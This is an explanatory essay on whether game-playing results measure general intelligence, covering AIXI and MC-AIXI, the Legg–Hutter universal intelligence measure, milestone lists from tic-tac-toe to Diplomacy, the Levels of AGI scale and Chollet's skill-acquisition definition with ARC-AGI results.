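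Another reason is the way suffix trees represent a board. A suffix tree has to examine the most recent bits in order, without skipping any. It can't go straight to the three squares of a column, so it needs separate branches for the different contents of the squares in between. It therefore has no compact way to represent "three in a column", and in this respect it is closer to MENACE's boxes than to the concepts in Yudkowsky's scheme. Veness and colleagues suggested fixing this in later versions by letting the trees branch on the answers to arbitrary yes-or-no questions about the history.

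### A score over all environments

Nine problems are a small sample, and somebody had to choose them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoid the choice by including every environment that a computer could simulate. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and their measure expresses this as a weighted sum:

```
Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)
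```

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale where the maximum is 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. AIXI has the highest possible score because it maximises expected reward under the same weights.

These weights heavily favour simple games. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. Suppose that this coin game has a complexity of 10 bits, tic-tac-toe 20 and chess 30. The real figures would be larger, and no program can compute them in general, but only the differences matter here.

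| Environment | Complexity | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 10 bits | 1/1,024 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 20 bits | 1/1,048,576 |
| Chess | 30 bits | 1/1,073,741,824 |

An agent that gets full marks in the coin game and zero in tic-tac-toe and chess scores about 0.00098, roughly a thousand times more than an agent with the opposite results, which scores about 0.00000095. Adding harder games doesn't remove the imbalance. The weights in the infinite sum add up to no more than 1, so the total weight of environments above a given complexity shrinks towards zero as that complexity rises. An agent could therefore fail in all of the most complex environments with almost no effect on its score.

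An environment that is simple in this sense takes few bits to describe, but it may still be very hard to do well in, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. A perfect chess opponent that searches every line to the end is a fairly short program, although no real computer could finish running it. The measure therefore gives some very hard games more weight than their difficulty would suggest.

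The measure also partly reflects how quickly an agent learns, because an agent usually misses rewards while it is learning. Legg and Hutter argue that solving a problem in the very long run may not take much intelligence, since trying a vast number of solutions might be enough. The MC-AIXI scores leave out learning speed, because Veness and colleagues measured average reward over 5,000 cycles after the program had learned, with exploration switched off. A program that needed ten times as much experience could have received the same score. That difference matters a great deal under François Chollet's later definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency.

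### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the machine that runs it. If a machine had a built-in instruction for tic-tac-toe, the game would need only a few bits. Any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter of fixed length, so switching between them changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. This is enough for pure prediction, because the bound on the number of errors also changes only by a constant. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an extra 20 bits makes it count for about a million times less.

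*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the problem is much worse for an agent that acts. For any fixed policy, such as always marking the lowest-numbered free square, Leike and Hutter construct a valid universal prior that they call the dogmatic prior. It gives a very large weight to a trap, an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives it zero reward forever once it does anything else.

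Suppose the trap has 100 times as much weight as the normal mixture of environments, and total reward ranges from 0 to 1. If the agent departs from the policy, it can expect at most about 0.0099, because it is almost certain it will get nothing. AIXI will therefore follow the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It never learns that the trap doesn't exist, because the trap and the normal environments look identical as long as the agent follows the policy.

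The Legg–Hutter measure has the same weakness. With a suitable choice of machine, any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and an AIXI built for a different machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter concluded in 2015 that the score is "entirely subjective". They also described AIXI as a relative theory that depends on the machine, whereas Hutter had called it "essentially uniquely defined" in 2012.

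One reply is that these machines are contrived and a natural one would not behave like this. Leike and Hutter call another of their examples unnatural. In that example, the machine is built so that no action makes any difference during the agent's lifetime. But the reply needs a criterion for what is natural, and they write that attempts to find one have so far failed.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Hutter and Legg, repeat the argument about a fixed-length interpreter in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, but accept that the choice may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a predictor on it. This would make the weights less arbitrary, but somebody would still have to decide which sources are interesting.

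An agent can explore more by using Thompson sampling, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes. It chooses an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real, so it will eventually test the trap. This extra exploration improves the agent, but the ranking of agents by the Legg–Hutter measure still depends on the machine.

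The objection weakens the case for combining results on small games into a single number for general intelligence, because without an agreed machine there is no neutral reason to give tic-tac-toe a large or small weight. It doesn't affect the experimental results themselves, such as whether MC-AIXI learned Kuhn poker.

### Programs that receive the rules

Researchers in an older field, now called general game playing, also try to build programs that can play many games, but they give the program the rules. In 1968 the French computer scientist Jacques Pitrat described a program that played various board games from rules written in a formal notation.

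Barney Pell, then at Cambridge, proposed a stricter version in 1992 called Metagame, in which a generator produces new games after the programmers have finished. If programmers know which game their program will play, they can analyse the game themselves and build in the results. The program's success may then come more from their intelligence than from anything in the program. Pell's games were symmetrical and chess-like, and he wrote a program, Metagamer, to play them.

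Michael Genesereth's group at Stanford University started an annual competition in 2005. Each program receives the rules at the beginning of a match, has a fixed time to prepare, and then has a fixed time for each move. The rules are written in the Game Description Language, which is based on logic. Here are some of the lines for tic-tac-toe:

```
(role xplayer)
(role oplayer)
(init (cell 1 1 b))
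(init (control xplayer))

(<= (legal ?p (mark ?m ?n))
    (true (cell ?m ?n b))
    (true (control ?p)))

(<= (next (cell ?m ?n x))
    (does xplayer (mark ?m ?n)))

(<= (goal xplayer 100)
    (line x))
```

The first four lines name the players, make one square blank and give X the first move. The next rule makes it legal for a player to mark a blank square on their turn. Another puts an X wherever the X player has just marked, and the last gives that player 100 points for a line. Other rules define what counts as a line. Only a few words, such as "legal", "next" and "goal", have a fixed meaning. The organisers can replace the others with nonsense, so a program can't recognise tic-tac-toe by looking for "cell" or "mark".

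With these rules, a program can search the whole game and play perfectly the first time it plays. For larger games, some of the best programs used Monte Carlo tree search, as MC-AIXI does. One of them, CadiaPlayer from Reykjavik University, won the competition in 2007 and 2008. Veness and colleagues cite its developers' work as evidence that MC-AIXI's rule for choosing which actions to explore works well in practice.

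General game playing tests whether a program can work out how to play from a complete description of the rules. MC-AIXI had to build its own description from experience, which is closer to situations outside games, where exact rules are rarely available. It could also handle chance and hidden cards, which the original Game Description Language could not express. But MC-AIXI's developers knew all nine problems in advance, and a competition with new games gives much better protection against programs being tailored to the test. The Gardner test, a later proposal, combines unfamiliar games with a score for how quickly a system learns them.

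### What breadth adds to success at one game

A program's success at several games can't be explained by a stored table or rule that works for only one. A table of tic-tac-toe moves would not help it play Kuhn poker, and neither would a rule for blocking two in a row. Legg and Hutter make a similar point about chess. They write that if the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it.

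Good scores on a fixed list of problems do not prove that a program is general, however. Nine specialised programs, bundled with a switch that selects the right one, would do as well on the nine problems as MC-AIXI. MC-AIXI's published design and source code show that it is not such a bundle, but its scores alone would not. The strength of Pell's proposal is that it tests programs on games their programmers had not foreseen, where a bundle would fail.

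How much success on many games shows also depends on how different the games are. The eight smaller problems have much in common, even though they include mazes, cards and a tiger. The agent never has more than nine possible actions, no observation takes more than 18 bits, and good play requires little planning. A method that counts which events usually follow which can therefore handle all of them. In Yudkowsky's terms, success on these problems may show that the method is generic, meaning it can be trained on many problems, without showing that it is generally intelligent.

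### From small games to larger ones

Hutter's hope rested as much on what he thought the program could go on to learn as on its scores. He thought that a variant of MC-AIXI could feasibly learn hundreds of 1980s arcade games by trial and error, which he said would be sensational. Something close to this happened within three years. In 2015 researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg and also Joel Veness and David Silver, who had both co-written the MC-AIXI paper, published a program called DQN that learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. It used the same settings for every game, but a fresh copy learned each one. DQN used a deep neural network and did not approximate AIXI. Hutter was largely right that one algorithm could learn many arcade games, but MC-AIXI's success at small games had not shown which algorithm would do it.

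Veness and colleagues acknowledged that their method does badly in any environment that a suffix tree of limited depth cannot predict, and that it needs an impractical amount of experience if the tree has to be large. They thought it unrealistic to expect the program to cope with real images or sound.

Later researchers have kept working on approximations. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Dynamic Hedge AIXI, which can add and remove models as it runs and groups detailed histories into broader states. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) describe an agent that predicts its future reward directly, without modelling the environment or searching ahead. They compared a runnable version with MC-AIXI on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, and theirs did better for the same computing time, partly because it can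 act much faster. They ran it for 100,000 cycles but stopped MC-AIXI at 10,000 and cut its simulations on the grid to keep the running time manageable. They note that MC-AIXI can still reach the best score with far more computation. The test problems in this line of work were no larger than those in the original experiments fifteen years earlier.

Genewein and colleagues write that practical algorithms that scale are still hard to find, and they compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a combustion engine. They see a possible connection with large language models. Training a model to predict text from the whole internet could roughly approximate AIXI's universal predictor, with the approximation improving as the model grows, and planning could be added on top. But they call the arguments for this incomplete and say AIXI's theory has not been the main driver of modern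 AI.

There is also a mathematical reason why good results in simple environments may be weak evidence about complex ones. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) considers a predictor whose average error is small when each environment is weighted by its simplicity. The error in a single environment can still grow in proportion to 2^K, where K is that environment's complexity, because complex environments have so little weight that even a very large error there barely affects the average. If the average error is 0.001, the error could be about 1 at 10 bits of complexity and about 1,000 at 20, ignoring constants. Planning can worsen this problem, because a planner tends to choose actions whose results the model overestimates.

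Suwandi proves that, in the worst case, infinitely many environments can behave this badly, but not that chess or any other particular game is one of them. The proof does mean that a program could predict tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a thousand other simple games almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about a more complex one.

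## Lists of milestones that run from easy games to hard ones

If good results on simple games are weak evidence about complex ones, one response is to try harder and harder games and record each win. This produces a milestone scale, an ordered list of achievements meant to show how far a system or a field has come towards general intelligence. The software developer Manuel Araoz maintains one online as a roadmap to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its first group, "toy-level intelligence", has eight milestones, all of which Araoz has marked as achieved. It starts with tic-tac-toe and goes on to checkers, chess, the quiz show Jeopardy!, Go, the video game StarCraft, poker and Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. Other groups include office work, household robots, novels and stand-up comedy.

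GreaterWrong's *Stages*, a copy of a short LessWrong wiki page last edited in January 2017, instead proposes measuring progress by the number of games that the best current AI can play "generally". This count excludes games that each need their own narrow program. Araoz's eight wins would add little to it, because eight different programs achieved them.

### Why games make attractive milestones

A game has a clear result, so nobody needs to judge whether the machine did well. Titles and ratings make it easy to compare a program with people. Games also range widely in difficulty. Tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand positions, while checkers has about 5 × 10^20, chess around 10^44 and Go about 2 × 10^170. The rules of chess don't change when computers improve, so a result from 1997 still means the same thing today.

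*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) makes a similar case for video games, one of seven scenarios it proposes for testing AGI. The system would get only the picture, sound and score, use the ordinary controls, and play some games its developers had never seen. The games could range from Pong, or something even simpler, to three-dimensional ones such as Tomb Raider. Researchers could then follow gradual progress, and people outside the field could easily see how well the system was doing.

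Some laboratories have reported their progress this way. GoodAI's *General AI team hits 2nd milestone* (2015) lists a program that could play Pong and a Breakout game as an achievement of the company's "general AI" project.

### What a scale needs

A list of game milestones needs a stable order, meaning that the harder games stay harder whichever program plays them and whoever ranks them. A system that can pass one milestone must also be able to pass all the earlier ones. Finally, passing each milestone must indicate some ability beyond the games on the list, or the list measures only skill at those games.

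The sociologist Louis Guttman developed the theory of cumulative scales in the 1940s for questionnaires about attitudes. On such a scale, the total score determines the result on every item. Eight games allow 256 combinations of passes and failures, but only nine are possible if the games form a cumulative scale. A system that scores five must have passed the first five games and failed the last three. If the scale were not cumulative, a score of five could mean any of 56 combinations.

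### The wins from checkers to Diplomacy

Araoz dates the tic-tac-toe milestone to Newell and Simon's program of 1972, although machines had played the game perfectly since the early 1950s. The other seven wins are listed below.

| Game | Year | Program | Result | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1994 | Chinook | Took the world title when the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew through illness after six draws | Search, with stored results for positions with few pieces |
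| Chess | 1997 | Deep Blue | Beat the world champion 3½–2½ | Search on special-purpose chips |
| Jeopardy! | 2011 | Watson | Beat two former champions | Text retrieval and statistical scoring of possible answers |
| Go | 2016 | AlphaGo | Beat Lee Sedol, a leading professional, 4–1 | Neural networks trained on human games and self-play, with tree search |
| StarCraft II | 2019 | AlphaStar | Ranked above 99.8 per cent of active online players | Neural networks trained on human games, then by self-play |
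| Six-player poker | 2019 | Pluribus | Beat professionals over 10,000 hands | Self-play, with search during the game |
| Diplomacy | 2022 | Cicero | Finished in the top 10 per cent of regular players in an online league | A language model for negotiation, combined with planning |

"Beating humans" means something different in almost every row, so the steadily rising dates support the order less than they seem to. Cicero counts as a success for ranking in the top tenth of a league, while Deep Blue had to defeat the world champion. By Cicero's standard, chess would have counted as beaten by 1983 at the latest, when a program called Belle earned a master's rating.

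The version of the game also matters. Araoz lists poker after StarCraft, but the program Libratus beat leading professionals at two-player poker in January 2017, two years before AlphaStar. The number of positions doesn't determine the order either. Othello has far fewer positions than chess, yet the first decisive match win over a reigning Othello champion came in August 1997, three months after Deep Blue's win at chess. The timing probably reflects how much effort researchers put into each game more than how hard the games are.

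The order also partly reflects hindsight, because all of these results were known by August 2026, when Araoz rearranged some items so that difficulty would increase within each group. Diplomacy is better evidence, because it was already on the list when Cicero succeeded. Outside games, the order is unreliable. Araoz says a robot copied a real object in paint in 2013, but he lists that task after a robot putting on clothes that fit it, which he still marks as unsolved.

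The steps are not cumulative either. Chinook could not play tic-tac-toe, and Deep Blue could play neither tic-tac-toe nor checkers. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) came closer because one learning algorithm mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but it trained a separate network for each. More recently, some reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, have lost at tic-tac-toe despite handling much harder problems. The list is cumulative only as a history of the field, since a milestone still counts as reached even if the next winner cannot play the earlier games.

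### Counting the games that one system can play

*Stages* avoids this last problem by giving credit only for games that the same system can play. It still needs rules for what counts as a separate game and a separate system. Chess with a shuffled back row might or might not count as a new game. DQN would score 49 if all its trained copies counted as one system and each Atari game counted, but each copy would score only 1 if it counted as a separate system.

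A deeper difficulty is what the count would lead to. GreaterWrong gives three possibilities and holds that one must be true:

- The current approach will produce an AI that can play any game, and that AI will be an AGI.
- The current approach will never produce an AI that can play any game.
- An AI that can play any game will not necessarily be an AGI.

A system that goes from mastering ten games to mastering 50 may be on its way to AGI, it may be about to meet a kind of game that its method can't handle, or it may eventually master every game and still be unable to run an office. These three cases cover every possibility, because the approach either can reach every game or can't, and if it can, the resulting system either is an AGI or isn't. The number of games mastered measures progress towards AGI only in the first case, and we can't tell from that number which case is true.

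### Chess as a proxy for reasoning

Chess was the most famous of these milestones, and early researchers expected it to have implications far beyond the game. Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Their expectation was reasonable because people need to plan, remember and concentrate to play chess well, the result is easy to measure, and no machine then played well by other means.

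Deep Blue grew out of a project that began at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985 and later moved to IBM. It lost its first match with Garry Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997. The 1997 machine had 480 chess chips and could examine about 200 million positions a second.

Despite its speed, Deep Blue could search with minimax only to a limited depth, typically six to eight moves, though much further along some lines. Where it stopped, an evaluation function scored the position on features such as material and king safety. The engineers designed these features with help from grandmasters and set many of their weights by analysing master games.

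Search can take the place of an idea. Suppose a chess program counts a pawn as 1 and a queen as 9, and its queen can capture a pawn that another pawn defends. If the program looks only at its own move, the capture scores +1 and seems good. If it also looks at the reply, the opponent takes the queen, the score falls to −8, and the program chooses another move. A person would say that the pawn is defended. The program avoids the mistake without any rule about defended pieces, and with a deeper search it avoids subtler mistakes in the same way.

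IBM estimated that Kasparov could examine about three positions a second. He nearly matched Deep Blue, which examined over 60 million times as many, so he must have chosen his moves very differently. Because of this difference, a machine's skill at chess doesn't imply that it can reason generally. The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that designers of tests for people assume that everyone who takes them shares the basic features of human intelligence. A person who plays chess well can usually reason about other things too, but Deep Blue could not.

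Deep Blue was still progress in a limited sense. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats it as perhaps the best example of an approach that made progress manageable through specialisation. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson observes that narrow goals such as game playing later helped to advance machine intelligence. A win can therefore be a milestone for the field when its method proves useful elsewhere, even if the winning program can do nothing else. A list that only marks chess as achieved doesn't show whether the win was this kind of milestone, because it leaves out the method.

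### Newman's argument about proxies

Steve Newman, a programmer who co-founded the company behind what became Google Docs, generalizes from cases like this in his 2023 essay *Toward Better AI Milestones*. He writes that people setting milestones often replace the question they care about, usually one about the real world, with an artificial proxy that is easier to evaluate. The proxy then turns out to be unexpectedly easy for AI, and Newman thinks this is connected to how easy it is to evaluate. Performance at chess is easy to evaluate because chess is a closed domain in which everything relevant is given, but this also allows solutions that work nowhere else.

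Newman's second example is the bar exam. GPT-4 could pass it, which he attributes to memorising vast amounts of training material, but at the time the model lacked the memory and reliable extended reasoning that legal practice requires. His contrasting case is self-driving cars, a real-world task on which progress had repeatedly fallen short of expectations. Three examples he chose himself are weak evidence for a general law, but the mechanism is plausible and fits Deep Blue well.

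Newman also warns about degenerate solutions, where a machine satisfies the wording of a milestone by luck or through a loophole. The program Racter "wrote" a book published in 1984, but people were interested in it only because a computer had produced it. Degenerate solutions are less likely in games but still possible. In 1979 a backgammon program beat the world champion 7–1 in a short match, and its developer, Hans Berliner, acknowledged that it had been lucky with the dice.

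Chess was supposed to stand for reasoning in general, but Deep Blue could reason only about chess. That objection would hold even if nobody knew how Deep Blue worked, so it differs from the moving of goalposts that critics might be accused of. Newman describes a cycle in which someone proposes a test, a program passes it, and people decide that the test never required intelligence because they understand how the program works. If understanding a method were enough to disqualify it, no machine could ever pass. Claude Shannon, who laid the foundations of computer chess, foresaw this reaction in 1950, when he wrote that a good chess program would force people either to accept that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking.

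Newman's own suggestions show how hard it is to find better milestones. He wanted milestones that are clearly defined, measure real impact, avoid proxies and have no degenerate solutions. One idea was to measure the percentage of open requests on public software projects that an AI can handle. But as AI improves, the requests it can handle will disappear from the list, so the percentage will stay near zero however capable it becomes, a problem that chess does not have. Newman concluded that only two of his milestones met every condition. One was doing very well in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and the other was doing the laundry in a stranger's house. The Putnam is a closed exam, so by his own reasoning it may also be a proxy.

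### Jobs instead of games

In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress toward human-level AI directly rather than by proxy, using the fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably. He argued that human-level AI would necessarily mean machines could do most of the tasks people are paid to do. His lecture slides on this "employment test" list jobs including convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. A page by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes the test as even more demanding than requiring a robot to earn a university degree the way a human student does.

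The test doesn't need the jobs to come in a fixed order, or a theory about what doing a job implies, because people already want to know whether machines can do the jobs. But thousands of specialised programs could pass it together, just as eight programs filled Araoz's list. Nilsson knew this and called for general-purpose systems that could learn any of the jobs. The fraction of jobs alone cannot show whether a system meets that requirement, because it concerns how the system comes to do the work.

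Adams and colleagues began a roadmap at a workshop in 2009 and made Nilsson's test its final goal. They placed their scenarios on a map with two axes, one for the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of individual development and the other for Lev Vygotsky's kinds of social learning. Besides video games, the scenarios include preschool, reading lessons, a high-school class and making coffee in an unfamiliar house. Each tests some of 14 areas of competence, such as memory, planning and social interaction.

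Adams and colleagues deliberately left these competences unordered. Researchers in developmental robotics usually start with perception and movement, while those who build systems around logic often start with language and inference, and a fixed order would favour one group's approach. This is a serious objection to any single sequence of milestones, whether or not they are games. Adams and colleagues judged progress by coverage instead. They thought a system that did well on tasks covering half of the competences, in several scenarios, would represent very substantial progress. They recognised that a bundle of narrow programs, which they call a "big switch statement", might pass a long list of tasks. To guard against this, they proposed using broad families of tasks and including many that require learning.

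### Levels of AGI

The best-known recent scale is Levels of AGI, which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out in *Position*. They compare it to the standard levels of driving automation, which give engineers and regulators a common vocabulary. They wanted people to be able to compare systems and discuss the risks at each stage without agreeing on a single moment when AGI arrives.

The scale rates performance and generality separately. Above the lowest levels, it compares performance with that of adults who have the relevant skill. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "Expert" the 90th, "Exceptional" (called "Virtuoso" until a later revision) the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. The scale classes systems as either narrow or general, and a general system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level. A system at the 95th percentile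 on a third of tasks and the 20th on the rest would not be an Expert AGI, or even a Competent one.

All the game programs are in the narrow column. Deep Blue and AlphaGo are rated Exceptional, and AlphaZero and the chess program Stockfish are rated Superhuman. The 2023 version of ChatGPT was in the general column as an "Emerging AGI", though it was much weaker at chess than Deep Blue, AlphaZero or Stockfish. A program that gets better at one game can move up the narrow column but stays in it. No tic-tac-toe program can be Superhuman, because a careful adult also draws every game.

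Morris and colleagues define the levels by what a system can do, not how it does it, which is the opposite of Yudkowsky's approach in 2001. They do require the ability to learn new skills, since nobody can prepare a system for every task in advance. But they propose no benchmark, and they leave open which tasks count and what share a system must pass. So two people could disagree about a system's level and have no way to settle it, which rarely happens with the result of a chess match.

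Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that generality is a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the five levels of generality they propose, which are based on how wide a range of tasks an agent has mastered. In their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), one of the higher levels requires success across most domains of human cognitive work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) goes further and rejects the idea of a single endpoint, because capabilities are uneven and will not all arrive together. It recommends tracking specific dangerous abilities instead, such as expert virology.

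Google DeepMind has itself moved towards a measure that is less like a ladder. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Morris and Shane Legg, propose a profile of ten faculties, such as perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would use private tasks and compare the system with a broad sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A profile can show that a system is excellent at reasoning but poor at learning, which a single level would hide. However, two systems with different strengths may have no clear ranking.

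### A scale that includes self-improvement

None of these scales measures whether a system can improve itself. Self-improvement is central to *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025), which is named after the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the energy they use. Chojecki scores an agent from 0 to 1 on ten axes, including autonomy, generality, planning, memory and self-revision, and combines the scores in a weighted geometric mean, which penalises uneven systems. With equal weights, an agent that scores 0.1 on generality and 0.9 on everything else has an overall index of about 0.72, compared with 0.82 for an ordinary average.

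The scale also has a self-improvement coefficient, κ, the gain in the index for each unit of resources the agent uses. To measure the effect of a revision, testers compare the agent with a frozen copy. In Chojecki's example, an agent adds a new indexing tool and its score rises from 0.78 to 0.84, while the frozen copy's score rises from 0.78 to 0.80. The revision gets credit only for the difference, 0.04. Testers then reduce that credit if people helped to propose, carry out or check the change.

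The levels run from fixed automation (AAI-0) to full AGI (AAI-4). To reach AAI-2, "self-improving AI", an agent must keep κ above zero for at least seven days in one domain and retain 80 per cent of its performance for a week while its software environment changes and nobody repairs it. A program that improved at tic-tac-toe through self-play would not qualify, because AAI-2 also has minimum scores for generality, planning and tool use.

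These criteria are far more explicit than anything in the game ladders, but the thresholds are Chojecki's own choices, and the index misrepresents the start of self-improvement. A zero on any axis makes the index zero. Agents at AAI-0 and AAI-1 score zero on self-revision by definition, so they all have an index of zero, however much they differ on the other axes. If such an agent scores 0.5 on every other axis and its first tiny improvement to itself raises self-revision to 0.01, its index jumps from 0 to about 0.28. κ then shows a large gain, although the agent can do almost nothing new. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), which develops the scale further, keeps a separate score for each family of abilities, equal to the agent's worst result on any set of tests in that family. An agent then reaches a level only if it passes the threshold in every family.

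## The argument that skill at a game is not intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks nobody prepared it for. A score at a fixed game measures skill rather than this efficiency, so Chollet argues that performance, which most milestone scales record, is the wrong thing to record.

### Buying skill with knowledge and practice

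A system that plays a game well relies partly on priors, the knowledge it has before it encounters the game, and partly on experience, the information it gets from practice or examples. The rest of its skill comes from generalising, or acting well in situations that differ from those it has encountered.

Developers can give a program unlimited priors, such as a stored table for tic-tac-toe that leaves it nothing to work out. They can also give it unlimited experience if the game takes little compute to simulate. A program with enough stored games can find the past position most like the current one and copy the move that worked. Chollet says that in both cases the developers "buy" skill. They can reach any score this way, so the score doesn't show how well the system generalises. If intelligence is the ability to generalise, the score doesn't show intelligence either.

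Whether skill at a game counts as intelligence depends on how intelligence is defined. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, described the field in 1968 as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them, and a chess program meets that description. Another tradition, which Chollet associates with John McCarthy, wanted machines that could handle tasks they had never seen. Chollet sides with McCarthy, since Minsky's description gives a machine credit for thinking done by its developers.

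For the same reason, Chollet asks whether a situation is new to the developers as well as to the system. Suppose a program contains the rule "block two in a row" and blocks correctly in a position it has never encountered. The position is new to the program, but the developers foresaw this kind of case. Barney Pell designed Metagame to address the same concern.

Chollet then distinguishes degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a familiar kind, as when an image classifier labels a new photograph of a cat. Broad generalisation means handling unforeseen situations across a wide category of tasks, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In his view, a program that plays tic-tac-toe by exhaustive search doesn't generalise at all, because it faces no uncertainty.

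Chollet still makes this argument. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports a 2025 talk in which he compared skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building new roads. A 2026 test gave an example of skill that depended on human preparation. People had built the model Claude Opus 4.6 a special harness, the software that manages a model's inputs, memory and tools, for one game. It scored 97.1 per cent on that game but zero on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The result covers only one model and two games. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reports Chollet's view that in such cases the harness is the human intelligence and the model merely executes it.

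### The formula

Chollet's measure compares what a system achieves with what it was given. With some of the notation simplified, it is:

```
intelligence over a scope =
    average, over the tasks T in the scope, of
    w(T) · θ(T) · Σ_C p(C) · GD(T,C) / [P(T) + E(T,C)]
```

The scope is the set of tasks on which testers judge the system. θ(T) is the level of skill they require at task T, and w(T) is a weight that makes skill at different tasks comparable. C is a curriculum, the sequence of situations and feedback from which the system learns, and p(C) is its probability. The sum therefore averages over possible curricula. For one task and one curriculum, the core of the formula is skill times generalisation difficulty (GD), divided by the sum of priors (P) and experience (E).

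Those last three quantities are fractions of the information in a solution. Chollet measures the information in something by the length of the shortest program that produces it, as Legg and Hutter do for environments. Suppose the shortest program that plays a game at the required level is 1,000 bits long. If the system's initial state already supplies 600 of those bits, its priors are 0.6.

Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training, again as a fraction of the 1,000 bits. Noise and information the system already knows don't count. But information the system fails to learn counts again the next time it appears, so a slow learner's total can rise far above 1.

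Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the solution not supplied by the system's initial state and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training, taken together. It is close to zero when training covers everything in the test, and high when a program could perform perfectly in training and still fail the test.

### Three players that draw every game

Three hypothetical players draw every game against a perfect opponent: a stored table of moves, a program that taught itself over 50,000 games, and a gifted child who has played ten. The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works.

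| Player | Skill | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored table | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-taught program | 1 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Child | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The table scores zero because its developers put the whole solution into it. The program began with little more than the legal moves, so it gets credit for learning. But it needed the same lessons many times, and by the end it had encountered nearly every position that could come up.

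The child already had many relevant ideas, including those of a line, a turn and an opponent who wants to win, and these count against the result. But if the players alternated who started, the child had at most 45 turns in ten games, while the game has 4,520 unfinished positions. To draw from then on, the child had to recognise that a threat in a new place is still a threat. On these figures, the child's score is 60 times the program's.

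### Moving the goalposts

Critics say that this argument moves the goalposts, because people disown each test once a machine passes it. Chollet replies that the critics confuse the process of learning with the skill it produces. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using abilities that would help with many other things, so skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person. With Deep Blue, IBM's engineers did most of the learning and produced the program. Chollet concludes that no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless that task is to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks.

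This argument works well for chess and tic-tac-toe, but less well for the tests that Chollet designed to measure skill acquisition. He wrote that passing the first, a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1, shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but not much about how intelligent a system is (quoted in Willison, 2025). When ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, appeared in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1 per cent. Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed scores above 97 per cent for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

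ARC Prize, the foundation behind these tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels when its harness preserved its reasoning between requests. The foundation had expected such efficiency to keep separating people from machines. It called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI.

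The charge that this moves the goalposts is only partly fair. ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Chollet also responded to the result by saying that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and bringing his forecast for AGI forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). His definition covers a scope of tasks, and games with fixed rules and goals are a small part of it.

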